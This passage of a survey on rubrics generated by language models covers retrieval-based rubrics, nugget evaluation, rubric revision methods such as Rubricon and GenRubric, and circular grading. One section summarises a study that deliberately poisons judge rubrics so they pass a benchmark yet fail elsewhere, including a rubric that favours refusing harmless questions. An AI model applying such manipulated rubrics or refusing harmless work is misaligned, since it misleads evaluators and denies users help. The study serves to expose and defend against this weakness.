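Chen and colleagues emphasise the average gap, which is nearly twice as large with the pipeline as with GPT-4o's rubrics. But this gap is in raw points, and some rubrics have more points than others. The six general criteria add up to 13 points, so their gap of 1.88 is 14% of the total. The positive weights in the heart rubric add up to 69. If that is typical, the pipeline's gap of 8.66 is about 13% of the total, no better than the general criteria. The pipeline and GPT-4o are almost equal on AUROC, which doesn't depend on the number of points. It measures how reliably the scores favour the correct answer, from 0.5 for chance to 1.

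The share of pairs in which the correct answer won, 38.2% against 30.4%, is better evidence for the pipeline. Most pairs still ended in a tie, presumably because no criterion mentioned the altered fact. Retrieval seems to help. When Chen and colleagues removed the targeted searches, the share of wins in their step-by-step comparison fell from 51% to 44%, and the gap in points halved.

GPT-4.1 both wrote the flawed answers and judged them, which makes the test easier. A model will probably recognise an error it knew how to introduce, and it can't deliberately introduce errors it doesn't know about. The test therefore can't show whether retrieved evidence helps a judge catch mistakes outside its own knowledge, which is the main reason for retrieving it. The paper also describes judging with Llama 3.3 70B, which avoids this overlap but creates another, because Llama also wrote the pipeline's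 rubrics.

A more practical test used the rubrics as feedback. Llama 3.1 8B answered 254 HealthBench questions, and Llama 3.3 70B used a rubric to list changes for the smaller model to make. A separate judge graded the answers before and after revision against the physicians' criteria. Scores rose from 59.0% to 68.2% with the pipeline's rubrics, to 65.7% with GPT-4o's, and to 64.4% when the model criticised the answer without a rubric. The physicians' own rubrics raised them to 74.1%, which is close to an upper limit because the same criteria were used for grading. Retrieved criteria are therefore somewhat better feedback than criteria written from the question alone, though criticism without a rubric produced more than half of the improvement.

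Each rubric takes six calls to the large model, about 10,900 tokens (words or pieces of words) and 43 seconds. Evidence synthesis uses half the tokens. Chen and colleagues consider this too slow for live conversations, but it takes far less time than the hour or so of human work behind each criterion in ResearchRubrics.

### Nuggets from a shared collection

Researchers who test search systems were grading answers against lists of facts, which they call nuggets, long before language models could write such lists. The method comes from TREC, a series of evaluations run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST's *Overview* of the 2003 question-answering track describes definition questions, such as who a person is or what a term means, which have no single short answer. A human assessor therefore wrote a list of facts for each question, much like a rubric, and marked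 as vital those that any good answer had to contain. The assessor then checked which facts each system's answer included.

*The Great Nugget Recall* (Pradeep, Campos and colleagues, 2025) describes AutoNuggetizer, a system that automatically writes grading criteria and checks answers against them. It was part of TREC 2024, where systems answered questions from Bing's search logs using a collection of 113 million web passages. One model picks out the passages related to a question. GPT-4o works through them, updating a list of up to 30 short facts, called nuggets. It then labels each nugget "vital" or "okay", keeps the top 20, and decides whether an answer supports each one fully, partly or not at all. The main score is the share of vital nuggets that the answer fully supports.

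One question is how African rulers contributed to the triangular trade, in which European merchants shipped enslaved Africans to the Americas. Pradeep and colleagues show five of the generated nuggets, four of them vital. The sample answer fully supports two of the vital nuggets: that the rulers captured and sold slaves to Europeans, and that their involvement was crucial to the scale of the trade. It only partly supports a third, that they exchanged slaves for firearms, and it omits the fourth, that they waged wars to capture more people. On the four vital nuggets shown, the answer would score 2/4, or 0.5, because partial support gets no credit.

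NIST's assessors needed about two and a half hours per question to write nuggets by hand, and about an hour to edit a list that GPT-4o had drafted. Pradeep and colleagues compared the fully automatic ranking of 45 sets of system answers with rankings based on the assessors' nuggets and verdicts. Kendall's tau was 0.887 when the assessors had edited GPT-4o's drafts (36 questions) and 0.727 when they had written the nuggets themselves (20 questions). With 20 questions in both cases, the first figure falls to 0.826, so the number of questions explains part of the difference. The rest may be anchoring, since assessors who start from a model's draft are likely to keep some of its choices. The 0.727 is therefore the fairer estimate of how closely the automatic method matches people working independently.

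The ranking is much less reliable for a single question. The average tau within a question was between 0.36 and 0.54, depending on the comparison. Agreement within a question was higher when people supplied the nuggets and GPT-4o only checked the answers, rising from 0.490 to 0.662 on the main score for the edited nuggets. Much of the disagreement therefore comes from which facts are chosen as nuggets.

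Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) improve the list itself in *DoGMaTiQ*. Their nuggets are questions with accepted answers, so two documents that express the same information differently can contribute to one nugget. They tested the method on English reports based on news articles in several languages, where the same fact may appear in Arabic, Chinese and Russian. The three-stage pipeline starts with documents that an existing search system has found for the topic.

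In the first, Claude 3.5 Sonnet summarises each document in its original language, then uses the summary to write one to six question-and-answer pairs in English. Li and colleagues added the summary because models that write pairs directly from a document tend to focus on minor details. They also have the model write each answer before its question, to discourage invented answers.

The second stage merges duplicates. One document might produce "What is the Statue of Liberty's height?" with the answer 305 feet, and another "How tall is the Statue of Liberty?" with the answer 93 meters. As separate statements, these could become two nuggets, and a report that gave the height would get credit twice. DoGMaTiQ keeps one question and accepts either answer. Checking every pair of questions with a large model would take a lot of computation, since 1,000 questions make 499,500 pairs. Instead, an embedding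 model, which turns texts with similar meanings into similar lists of numbers, finds the likely duplicates, and a large model checks only those. The large model also removes answers that seem implausible and determines whether a report must give all the remaining answers or just one.

The last stage keeps the best 20 nuggets. A model rates each one on 19 qualities, including clarity, relevance and how well it fits the user's background and goals. A simple classifier then combines the ratings. Li and colleagues trained it to distinguish human-written nuggets from generated ones that matched none of them. This works surprisingly well. The table gives Kendall's tau for 59 systems in TREC's 2025 RAGTIME track. GINGER is an earlier method that generates nuggets as statements.

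| Source of nuggets | Agreement with human-written nuggets, model judging both | Agreement with human-written nuggets and human judging |
|---|---|---|
| 20 random nuggets from the pipeline | 0.591 | 0.372 |
| GINGER | 0.640 | 0.421 |
| DoGMaTiQ | 0.734 | 0.505 |
| People | | 0.578 |

A tau of 0.734 means that the two rankings put about 87% of pairs of systems in the same order, and a tau of 0.505 means about 75%. The gap is mostly due to the judge. The 0.734 comes from using an automatic judge, Auto-ARGUE, to check the reports against both sets of nuggets. If it was too lenient with a certain style of report, it probably made the same mistake in both rankings, so they still agreed. The 0.505 comes from a comparison with a reference ranking for which people had judged the reports, so Auto-ARGUE's mistakes counted as disagreement. Even human-written nuggets reached only 0.578 with this judge.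 DoGMaTiQ is not far behind human nuggets when the same automatic judge applies them, but a fully automatic ranking still puts about a quarter of the pairs in the wrong order.

Including many weak systems can inflate tau, because they are easy to tell apart from the good ones. Li and colleagues checked for this by keeping only the top-priority entry from each of 12 teams, and tau barely changed, from 0.734 to 0.748. On the 2024 NeuCLIR track, agreement with fully human grading was 0.586, compared with 0.630 for human-written nuggets.

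### Rubrics for similar questions

*RubricRAG* (Dhole, 2026) retrieves existing rubrics for similar questions, not evidence about the subject. For each new HealthBench question, an embedding model finds the 20 most similar questions in a training set. Qwen3-14B, an open model from Alibaba, then reads those questions and their physician-written rubrics and writes a rubric for the new question.

Dhole compared the generated rubrics with the physicians' rubrics for 300 questions. A small model rated how similar each generated criterion was to each of the physicians' criteria. The similarity score is 2PR/(P + R), where P is the average best-match rating for the generated criteria and R is the average best-match rating for the physicians' criteria. Dhole also had a judge grade a physician-written answer to each question twice, once with each rubric, and measured how similarly the two sets of scores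 ranked the answers.

| What Qwen3-14B read | Similarity to physicians' rubric | Rank correlation of scores | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 0.521 | 0.426 | −0.04 |
| Rubrics for 20 random questions | 0.548 | 0.466 | 0.40 |
| Rubrics for 20 similar questions | 0.558 | 0.495 | 0.37 |
| The same, with reasoning turned off | 0.567 | 0.545 | 0.41 |

For comparison, the average score under the physicians' own rubrics was 0.37. Similar questions helped, but by less than the best row suggests. In the first three rows, where the model reasoned at length before writing, choosing similar questions over random ones added 0.010 to the similarity and 0.029 to the correlation. Turning the reasoning off added about as much to the similarity and more to the correlation. Dhole did not try random examples with the reasoning off, so it is unclear how much of the best result comes from retrieval.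 On ResearchRubrics, the same method raised similarity from 0.514 (question only) to 0.576, again with the reasoning off.

The negative average in the first row is odd, since physicians wrote the answers. An example in the paper suggests a reason. A user writes that she is in labour at a small rural health post without a surgery unit and asks what to do if there are complications. From the question alone, Qwen wrote five criteria with positive weights, totalling 17, and five with negative weights, totalling −17. A perfect reply would meet all ten and score zero, because the negative criteria also describe good behaviour. One takes off 5 points if the reply "avoids suggesting any home management of complications without professional care".

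Examples of finished rubrics show the model how negative weights work, and random examples do this almost as well as similar ones, so some of the benefit of retrieval here has little to do with medicine. That benefit would be easy to get in other ways, such as having a program flag any negatively weighted criterion that starts with "avoids" or "does not". Qwen still made this mistake after reading similar examples, writing a rubric that deducts 10 points for avoiding unsafe interventions.

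Retrieved rubrics made the criteria more specific. By a loose standard of similarity, the generated rubrics missed 41% of the physicians' criteria, down from 56%. But 17% of pairs of generated criteria largely repeated each other, up from 13%. In the labour example, the new rubric both rewards a reply for telling the woman to seek a transfer and penalises it for not stressing the transfer. HealthBench's own rubrics also contain such pairs, so the model may have learned to write them from those rubrics.

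In the same example, the generated rubric omits several of the physicians' criteria that the retrieved rubrics didn't supply. The physicians wanted the reply to explain that if the umbilical cord slips out first, the woman should raise her hips and not try to push it back. They also wanted advice on massaging the uterus if she bleeds heavily after the birth, and they penalised telling her to perform manoeuvres that a woman in labour can't do on herself. The generated rubric does give 7 points for recommending a birth plan with a designated means of transport, which is good advice for a pregnant woman but comes too late for one already in labour. That requirement could easily have come from a rubric for an earlier stage of pregnancy.

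Dhole's last test measured whether the rubrics help a judge choose the better of two answers. The good answers were again the physicians'. A larger Qwen model wrote the bad ones by answering each question while following rubrics for other, randomly chosen questions. Judges preferred the good answer more often with RubricRAG's criteria than with criteria written from the question alone or with random examples. But the bad answers were written to meet the requirements of a different question, so almost any specific criterion should help to spot them. This makes the test much easier than the one with a single altered fact, and it doesn't measure whether RubricRAG would help a judge find a wrong dose in an otherwise excellent reply.

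### How independent retrieved criteria are

Chen and colleagues describe the facts extracted by their pipeline as the "ground truth" for its audit. These facts come from outside the model, which can be a real improvement for a recent drug or an obscure dose. But the model still controls much of the process that turns a source into a criterion.

The model writes the search queries, so the search mostly returns information on possibilities the model has already identified. Suppose a user asks about a persistent dry cough and mentions taking ramipril, a blood pressure drug that often causes one. A model that links the drug to the cough will search for the side effect and write a criterion about it, but a model that misses the link may search only for causes of a cough. That search may still return a general page that mentions the side effect, but little would prompt the model to connect it to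 this user. The audit won't help if the fact is missing from the five excerpts the search returned, because it checks the draft only against those excerpts. The audit could even do harm, because it tells the model to delete criteria that the retrieved facts don't support, including correct ones based on the model's training.

A model also chooses which retrieved results to use. *Criteria-Based LLM Relevance Judgments* (Farzi, 2025) cites research in which models judged irrelevant passages to be relevant because the passages shared words with the query. The public health statement in the heart rubric may have been included for this reason. Like the question, it is about heart disease, but it has nothing to do with how long this person might live.

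The biggest decision in writing criteria from documents is which facts matter. Li and colleagues also ran DoGMaTiQ with Llama 3.3 70B writing the nuggets instead of Claude, keeping the rest of the method the same. Agreement with the ranking from human-written nuggets fell from 0.734 to 0.319. Part of the drop probably comes from ten systems that used Crucible, an answering system that also ran on Llama and scored unusually well on Llama's nuggets. When the reference ranking came from people's judgments of the reports instead, the two versions tied at 0.505, though Claude's nuggets ordered the top systems better. Still, the difference between the versions suggests that the documents alone don't determine the criteria.

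Li and colleagues found that choosing nuggets by how many documents mention them did worse than choosing them at random, with a tau of 0.541 compared with 0.591. News reports often repeat background details that no reader asked for. The best classifier had learned from nuggets that people wrote, so the improvement came from human judgment rather than the documents.

Human-written and generated nuggets can still differ a great deal. For a topic on the Murchison meteorite, Li and colleagues matched ten human-written nuggets with their closest generated ones, and only two pairs were clearly the same question. One human-written question was what the discovery of sugars in the meteorite indicates about the origin of life on Earth, while the closest generated question was which method researchers used to discover the sugars. A report could answer the generated question correctly without explaining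 why the discovery matters.

The sources can also be out of date or disagree. The NHS invites women for breast screening from the age of 50, while US guidance recommends starting at 40. Both kinds of source are on the approved list, and a user may not mention where she lives. Chen and colleagues write that their evidence step resolves conflicts, but they only instruct the model to record them. They give it no rule for choosing between sources or preferring the more recent one. A good rubric would accept either age or require the reply to ask about the country, but the model would have to add that criterion without being told to.

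DoGMaTiQ handles disagreement by removing answers that look implausible or contradict the others. This is a reasonable way to catch a stray error, but with news it can remove the correct answer. If four articles repeat an early death toll and one gives the corrected figure, the corrected figure is the one that contradicts the others. Candidates that search the same collection will tend to find the early figure too, and they would get credit for it.

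Retrieval at least lets people check where a criterion came from. DoGMaTiQ records the source documents for each answer. The medical pipeline records a web address for every excerpt, but its finished rubrics contain only the criterion, its category and its points. A doctor who wanted to know why a reply about life expectancy should mention heart disease in both women and men would have to search the intermediate files for the source page.

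## How generated criteria are tested and revised

Criteria written from good sources can still make grading worse. Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling*, had GPT-4o choose the better answer in 350 difficult pairs. It was right 55.6% of the time without a rubric, but only 42.9% of the time, worse than guessing, when it first wrote a rubric from the question alone. Kawabata and Sugawara, in *C2*, also found that poor rubrics mislead the models that use them. Developers therefore test a draft rubric on sample answers, then add or delete criteria based on the results.

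### What revision aims at

Tkachenko and colleagues at Handshake AI designed their method, Rubricon, around three aims. Better answers should score higher. The rubric should cover the requirements that matter and the mistakes that models actually make, so that a flawed answer can't get a high score. It should also leave room for stronger models to score higher. They want the shortest rubric that does all this, because every criterion adds to the cost of judging and takes an expert time to review.

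Draft rubrics can include criteria that barely distinguish between answers. In one HealthBench question, the user's friend has eaten peanuts, has severe throat swelling and trouble breathing, and is turning pale. The user asks whether over-the-counter medicine is enough. GPT-5.1's draft rubric has 19 criteria, and one of them requires the answer not to present itself as a substitute for emergency care. Nearly any answer will meet this, since the obvious reply is to call an ambulance. A criterion that every answer meets can't change how they rank, but it brings their scores closer together. If two answers earn 6 and 4 points out of 10, and the rubric gains another 10 points that both earn, their scores go from 0.6 and 0.4 to 0.8 and 0.7.

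Another criterion asks for a tone that is urgent yet calm. One answer to this question opens in capital letters, and a judge could reasonably pass it for being urgent or fail it for not being calm. Three other criteria test, in different words, whether the answer treats over-the-counter medicine as enough. An answer that recommends only antihistamines loses credit three times, though nobody decided that this mistake was three times as bad as the others.

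Shen and colleagues work out what overlap costs in a simplified case. Suppose a rubric has m equally weighted criteria, each of which leans toward the better of two answers by the same amount μ, with random error of variance σ². If the errors of any two criteria have correlation r, then

P(wrong choice) ≤ exp(−(μ²/2σ²) × m/(1 + (m − 1)r))

The last fraction is the effective number of independent criteria. With 20 criteria and no correlation, it is 20. With a correlation of 0.5, it is 20/10.5, or about 1.9, and adding more criteria of the same kind would never raise it above 2. The formula also assumes that every criterion tends to give better answers higher scores. Some criteria do the opposite, so revision has to include finding and deleting those as well as adding new ones.

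### How Rubricon revises a rubric

Rubricon (October 2026) needs no human labels, and any language model can write its rubrics. It starts with sample answers to the question from two models, one known to be stronger than the other. In the experiments, GPT-5.1 wrote the rubric and five of the sample answers, and Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model, wrote the other three. GPT-5 mini checked each answer against each criterion three times.

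The main measure is the strong–weak edge, which Tkachenko and colleagues adapted from a filter that Shen and colleagues had used. For a criterion c, it is

e(c) = (pass rate among the stronger model's answers) − (pass rate among the weaker model's answers)

Rubricon calculates a criterion's edge by subtracting the share of weaker answers that meet it from the share of stronger answers that do, and deletes any criterion with an edge below −0.10. If four of the five stronger answers and one of the three weaker answers meet a criterion, its edge is 0.80 − 0.33 = +0.47, so Rubricon keeps it. If two of the five stronger answers and two of the three weaker answers meet it, the edge is 0.40 − 0.67 = −0.27, so Rubricon deletes it.

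The whole procedure has six steps:

1. GPT-5.1 writes five draft rubrics separately, after reading the question, the stronger model's answers and any expert material. Rubricon keeps the draft with the highest average edge.
2. GPT-5.1 looks through the other four drafts for criteria that fill a gap in the chosen one.
3. It splits the question into separate requirements and writes criteria for any that the rubric doesn't fully cover.
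4. It writes the weakest plausible answer that still meets every criterion. A separate call, which includes only the question and this answer, lists the answer's faults. GPT-5.1 turns the faults that the rubric missed into new criteria.
5. It writes an answer meant to satisfy the whole rubric. Another separate call lists what a good answer would still need, and GPT-5.1 turns those omissions into criteria too.
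6. Rubricon deletes criteria with an edge below −0.10, along with any that a model flags as easy for a weak or evasive answer to meet.

Steps 2 to 6 then run a second time on the revised rubric.

Steps 4 and 5 produced some useful criteria for a HealthBench question in which a Nigerian villager asks whether lidocaine, a local anaesthetic, is available nearby. The deliberately weak answer led to a criterion about distinguishing the gels and creams that pharmacies sell from the injections that clinicians give before stitches or a tooth extraction. The deliberately good answer led to one about naming a local source, such as a mission clinic or a licensed medicine vendor. Neither criterion was in the first draft, though a doctor might well have thought of both.

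To prevent invented content, the prompt for turning faults into criteria also lets a criterion demand a specific name, number or date only if that detail can be taken from the question, worked out by ordinary reasoning, or recalled from common knowledge. A rule like this could have blocked the criterion in Compute as Teacher that required an admission note to list a statin the user had never mentioned.

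### How much the steps help

Tkachenko and colleagues tested the rubrics on eight new answers per question, from various GPT, Claude and Gemini models. GPT-5 mini scored each answer once with the generated rubric and once with an expert's. The table shows how similarly the two sets of scores ranked the answers, as an average Spearman correlation over four benchmarks: HealthBench, PRBench, ProfBench (finance, consulting and physics) and ACE (everyday consumer questions).

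| Stage | Correlation with expert rubrics | Criteria per rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Average first draft | 0.359 | 20.6 |
| Best of five drafts | 0.364 | 20.6 |
| Gaps filled from other drafts | 0.362 | 23.9 |
| Question's requirements checked | 0.362 | 24.6 |
| Faults of a weak answer added | 0.388 | 28.3 |
| Omissions of a good answer added | 0.395 | 31.0 |
| Pruned | 0.408 | 26.7 |
| After second round | 0.428 | 32.3 |

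About half of the first round's gain came from using the deliberately weak answer. Choosing the best draft, borrowing from the other drafts, and checking the question made almost no difference on average.

A much cruder method, pooling all the criteria from the five drafts with duplicates included, did nearly as well as the first round, with a correlation of 0.402. But the pooled rubric has 103 criteria, about three times as many as the final Rubricon rubric. Borrowing selected criteria from the same drafts had not helped, so pooling probably works by averaging out the quirks of each draft rather than by adding requirements that the best draft lacked.

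Several more sophisticated methods failed. Models asked to remove duplicates either deleted distinct criteria or left the duplicates in. Showing the rubric author expert rubrics for other questions did not help, although the same approach gave Dhole a modest gain. A coding agent that had the same model and materials but could choose its own procedure wrote rubrics that averaged 0.318, below even Rubricon's first drafts.

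The best competing method, Shen and colleagues' recursive decomposition, scored 0.393, which was 0.035 below Rubricon. Rubricon's lead varied by benchmark. It was largest on ACE (0.385 compared with 0.316), which has only 80 questions. On ProfBench, which has 28 questions, the lead was well within the margin of error. On the two large benchmarks, PRBench and HealthBench, the leads were only 0.019 and 0.023.

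A correlation of 0.428 is far from agreement with experts. *GenRubric* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a rough idea of what it means in practice, because it tested rubrics with almost the same correlation, 0.427, on a different set of questions. The generated and expert rubrics put about two-thirds of pairs of answers in the same order (Kendall's tau was 0.34), where chance would give half. They agreed on the best of eight answers about a third of the time.

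As with DoGMaTiQ's 0.734, Rubricon's figure may be too high because one judge, GPT-5 mini, applied both rubrics. But two experts who wrote rubrics separately wouldn't agree perfectly either, so it is unclear how high the correlation could realistically go. Tkachenko and colleagues recommend that experts always review the finished rubrics.

Rubricon's rubrics also worked better in training than those from recursive decomposition. Tkachenko and colleagues trained Qwen3.5, with 9 billion parameters, on 1,204 HealthBench questions, using one set of rubrics or the other. On 500 other questions, graded against the physicians' criteria, the model trained with Rubricon's rubrics scored 73.9%, and the other scored 70.8%. The difference was 3.15 points (95% confidence interval 2.07 to 4.27), or 2.7 and 3.5 points when measured with two other judges. Again, the interval doesn't include variation between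 training runs. The researchers also didn't compare these results with a model trained on Rubricon's first drafts, so it is unclear how much of the score is due to revision.

### When the stronger model is worse

The filter relies on the stronger model giving better answers. GPT-5.1 surely answers better than Llama 3.1 8B overall, but Rubricon applies the filter to each criterion separately, and a stronger model can be worse in a particular respect. Shen and colleagues say this is likely where people may prefer a refusal, or an answer that is shorter, more cautious or clearer about uncertainty. They regard their filter as a rough check and recommend turning it off for such questions, exempting certain criteria or comparing several strong models.

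Deleting criteria can improve a rubric, as it did for the peanut question. In the first round, Rubricon added a criterion against stating with certainty that the friend did or didn't have anaphylaxis, a life-threatening allergic reaction. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had written "what you're describing is anaphylaxis" and failed, while Gemini 2.5 Flash had written "could be anaphylaxis" and passed. This put Gemini's answer ahead, although Claude's scored higher on the physicians' rubric. The criterion had a negative edge, so Rubricon deleted it, along with six that were too easy to meet. The correlation with the physicians' rubric on this question rose from 0.420 to 0.925.

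Speaking plainly is right when someone's airway is closing, but if the user had described a vague ache with a dozen possible causes, a criterion against overconfident diagnosis would be a good one. If the stronger model tended to diagnose too confidently and so failed this criterion more often than the weaker model, Rubricon would delete the criterion. The rubric would then no longer penalize overconfident diagnosis in any model.

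In these experiments, GPT-5.1 was both the stronger model and the rubric author, so pruning could delete criteria that expose the author's own weaknesses. This is an inference from how the rule works, since neither team measured how often it deletes good criteria or whether the pruned rubrics favour particular models. The lidocaine question illustrates how this could happen. Rubricon deleted a criterion that required the answer to say it couldn't replace a consultation, again because of a negative edge. GPT-5.2's answer had failed that criterion and Gemini 3 Flash's had met it, so the deletion helped a model closely related to the rubric author. The deletion was probably harmless here, because the physicians' rubric also scored GPT-5.2's answer higher, by 0.705 to 0.410.

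With only eight sample answers, a good criterion can also be deleted by chance. If all three weaker answers meet a criterion and one of the five stronger answers doesn't, the edge is −0.20 and the criterion is deleted. If both models meet a criterion 70% of the time in the long run, the edge would still fall below −0.10 in about 36% of samples, assuming independent answers and a perfect judge. Under the same assumptions, even a criterion that the stronger model meets 80% of the time and the weaker one 60% would be deleted in about 17% of samples. More sample answers would fix this at some cost. A person could also read the deleted criteria, since the first round removes only about four per rubric.

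Selecting drafts by their average edge penalizes valid criteria that no current model meets. Such a criterion has an edge of zero, which lowers its draft's average, even though it provides the headroom that Rubricon is meant to add. Choosing the draft with the highest average raised the correlation by only 0.005, so picking one at random would lower it very little.

### Other ways to guide revision

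Recursive decomposition tests whether a criterion is too broad. A language model reads eight sample answers and writes a first set of criteria. If more than two of the answers meet a criterion, the model splits it into narrower ones. For the peanut question, "says what to do while waiting for the ambulance" might become separate criteria on how the friend should sit or lie, on withholding food and drink, and on being ready to perform CPR. The method discards criteria that overlap with others or that favour a weak model's answers over a strong one's. It stops after 15 rejections, when the average rubric has grown from about 7 criteria to 20. Finally, it reduces the weight of criteria whose verdicts are correlated.

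On the 350 pairs, the full method raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 55.6% with no rubric to 73.3%. Much of the gain came from reading the sample answers, since a rubric that GPT-4o wrote from them in one attempt already reached 66.8%. The splitting, filtering and weighting also seem to help, adding another 6.5 points. With Llama 3.1 405B as rubric author and judge, the one-attempt rubric scored 56.0%, slightly below no rubric, and the full method reached 64.8%.

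This method gets its outside information from other models' answers. Half of the samples GPT-4o used came from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and when Shen and colleagues used only GPT-4o's own answers, accuracy dropped from 73.3% to 62.3%. The test questions cover knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding, so Gemini's answers may sometimes simply have given GPT-4o the correct result, help that the judge without a rubric did not have.

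*OpenRubrics* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) uses pairs of answers for which the preferred one is already known, and these preferences are its outside information. A model compares the two answers and writes criteria that explain the preference. Some are hard rules, which state explicit demands such as a word limit, and others are principles, which describe qualities the user didn't spell out. Liu and colleagues keep the examples in which applying the criteria gives the recorded preference, and train a rubric writer and a judge on them. The trained system outperformed other reward models (models that score answers for training) of the same size by 8.4%.

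In tests by Tkachenko and colleagues, OpenRubrics had an average correlation of only 0.167 with expert rubrics. But OpenRubrics used an 8-billion-parameter model that was given only the question, while Rubricon used GPT-5.1 with sample answers and, on two benchmarks, expert-written material. Because of these differences, the comparison is weak evidence about which revision signal is better.

GenRubric, from August 2026, relies on agreement among a model's own drafts. The model writes eight rubrics for a question. A second, fixed model writes an answer to suit each rubric and then grades every answer with every rubric. A rubric earns a reward equal to the average score of its answer:

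reward of rubric i = (1/8) Σⱼ (score of answer i under rubric j ÷ maximum score under rubric j)

Suppose a thorough rubric leads to an answer that scores 0.9 under that rubric and 0.7 under each of the seven other rubrics. The thorough rubric's reward is the average, (0.9 + 7 × 0.7)/8, or about 0.73. A narrow rubric might lead to an answer that scores 1.0 under its own criteria but only 0.4 under each of the others, for a reward of about 0.48. Reinforcement learning makes the model more likely to write rubrics like the thorough one. Smaller rewards encourage criteria that separate the answers, and a penalty discourages criteria that always give the same verdicts as each other.

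The small, 8-billion-parameter version of GenRubric reached a correlation of 0.452 with expert rubrics, slightly above GPT-5.2's 0.434 on the same questions. When Chen and colleagues kept only the three answers that the experts' rubric ranked highest, the correlation fell to 0.209 for GenRubric and 0.171 for GPT-5.2. Most of the overall agreement therefore comes from separating strong answers from weak ones, which matters less as models improve.

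GenRubric learns from less outside information than the other methods, but it still relies on a fixed model to write and grade the answers and on initial training with about 207,000 model-written rubrics, 180,000 of them from RubricHub. That initial training alone raised the 8-billion-parameter model's correlation from 0.169 to 0.324. Without it, training with the agreement reward raised the correlation to only 0.281. Like Compute as Teacher, the method can't correct a mistake that all eight drafts share. If only one draft includes an important requirement, that draft gets little reward for it, because the requirement carries no points in the other seven.

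Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Support Vector Rubrics*, return to human preferences but concentrate on the hardest cases. Their method, from June 2026, doesn't write a new rubric for each question. It builds a bank of about 1,000 criteria from pairs of answers and learns which ones apply to which kinds of question. To compare answers A and B, it adds up

F = Σ αᵢ wᵢ zᵢ

where αᵢ is the relevance of criterion i to the question and wᵢ is its general importance. The verdict zᵢ is positive if the criterion favours A and negative if it favours B, with a size of up to 1.25. Suppose A is a short email, as the user requested, and B wanders into other topics. A criterion about keeping to the request might have αw = 0.4 and z = 1.25, contributing 0.50. One about completeness might slightly favour B, with αw = 0.2 and z = −0.25, contributing −0.05. The total is 0.45, so A wins.

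After each round of training, the method finds the answer pairs it still gets wrong or barely gets right, called support pairs. A model makes these cases even harder by writing new answers that are plausible but worse than the preferred ones. The method then derives more criteria from these cases and removes any that are redundant or seldom useful.

With gpt-oss-120b as judge, this method scored 82.8% on RubricBench, a set of deliberately difficult pairs, compared with 59.0% for rubrics the judge wrote itself and 83.1% for human-written ones. However, RubricBench takes some of its pairs from HelpSteer3, the collection of human preferences that also supplied the training data. Sun and colleagues removed training examples that shared runs of 13 words with the test, which should catch direct copies, but the method could still have learned what HelpSteer3's annotators tend to like. On three other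 benchmarks, it averaged 87.2%, compared with 87.0% for the same judge without a rubric.

The human preferences seem to matter most for setting the weights. When Sun and colleagues kept the selected criteria but weighted them equally, accuracy on RubricBench fell from 82.8% to 64.3%. The bank also has a gap in what its criteria cover. When a user asked for help polishing a personal statement, none of the criteria the method used checked whether the answer had done the task, and the method ranked a list of tips above an answer that contained the revised statement.

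### Revisions that pass their tests and still do harm

A revised rubric can do well on the answers that developers use to test it and badly elsewhere. Ding, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubrics as an Attack Surface*, call this rubric-induced preference drift. They studied general rubrics for comparing any two answers, not lists of criteria for a single question. They used one set of human preferences as the benchmark for approving a revised rubric, and another to represent the target domain, where developers would use the rubric.

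The team deliberately searched for harmful rubric edits. It gave a rewriting model examples of the judge's mistakes on the benchmark, mixed with correct judgments from the target domain that the team had labelled as mistakes. Nothing in the model's input therefore indicated that its edits were making the rubric worse. From the resulting rubrics, the team chose one that did at least as well as the original on a benchmark sample and as badly as possible on a target sample.

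In the worst case, for harmlessness, the judge's accuracy on the benchmark rose from 68.6% to 70.6% while its accuracy in the target domain fell from 82.6% to 54.7%, a drop of 27.9 points. The largest drop for helpfulness was 9.5 points. One harmful rubric treated not engaging as the safest choice, so it favoured refusals even when the question was harmless. Reading the rubrics might not have exposed the problem, because people who compared the harmful rubrics with the originals tended to prefer the harmful ones.

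Ordinary revision is much less dangerous. When Ding and colleagues tuned rubrics only to do well on the benchmark, the same judge's accuracy in the target domains changed by between −4.7 and +2.4 points. Developers should therefore not expect damage on the scale of the 27.9 figure, which shows how much a benchmark can fail to detect.

The usual safeguards helped only a little in the worst case, a drop of 27.9 points. A majority vote of three judges reduced the drop to 25.7 points, and requiring the rubric to pass a second benchmark did not reduce it. The second benchmark did reduce the largest helpfulness drop from 9.5 points to 4.3. A more direct safeguard is to check the revised rubric against human judgments from the domain where developers will use it, and to report results for each domain separately.

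Support Vector Rubrics shows why separate results matter even when nobody is looking for harmful edits. Its average on the three other benchmarks was almost the same as that of the judge without a rubric, because gains elsewhere, mainly in following precise instructions, offset lower accuracy on two sets of safety questions. Accuracy was 82.8% on one set, compared with 91.4% without a rubric, and 72.4% on the other, compared with 83.3%.

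## What makes grading circular

Several methods described so far use one model in more than one role. Whether this distorts the scores depends mostly on what the graders have in common with the candidate.

Grading is circular when the standard or the verdict depends on the candidate, or on something the candidate shares with its graders, so that a good score is weak evidence of a good answer. The evidence gets weaker as more bad answers pass. Suppose half of a candidate's answers are good, and 90% of the good ones pass. If an independent grader also passes 10% of the bad ones, 90% of the passing answers are good. If the grader shares the candidate's misconceptions and passes 60% of the bad ones, only 60% of the passing answers are good.

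A circular grade can still be correct. If the candidate and the rubric author both take a dose from the same drug reference, and the dose is right, the candidate deserves the credit. But it would have received the same credit if the reference had listed the wrong dose.

### Which roles overlap

| Overlap | Example | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Rubric author and judge | Llama 3.3 70B writes medical criteria, then judges answers with them | The judge misses the author's mistakes |
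| Rubric author and candidate | GPT-5.1 writes criteria for grading GPT-5.2 | The rubric omits what the candidate omits |
| Judge and candidate | A model judges its own replies | The judge overrates answers like its own |
| Candidate and the grader's tools | A developer improves a system using the rubric that will grade it | The system learns to satisfy the grader |

The last overlap can occur even when people do the judging. *A bilingual AI audiologist built through rubric-guided closed-loop engineering outperforms human audiologists* (2026) describes a system that its developers improved with a 21-item rubric and then compared with human audiologists on the same 21 items. The raters didn't know which consultations came from the system but, as the paper acknowledges, blinding them didn't remove the circularity, because they used the rubric that had shaped the system.

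Overlaps also vary in degree. The model that writes the criteria and the model being graded may be the same model, two models from one family, or unrelated models trained on largely the same web pages.

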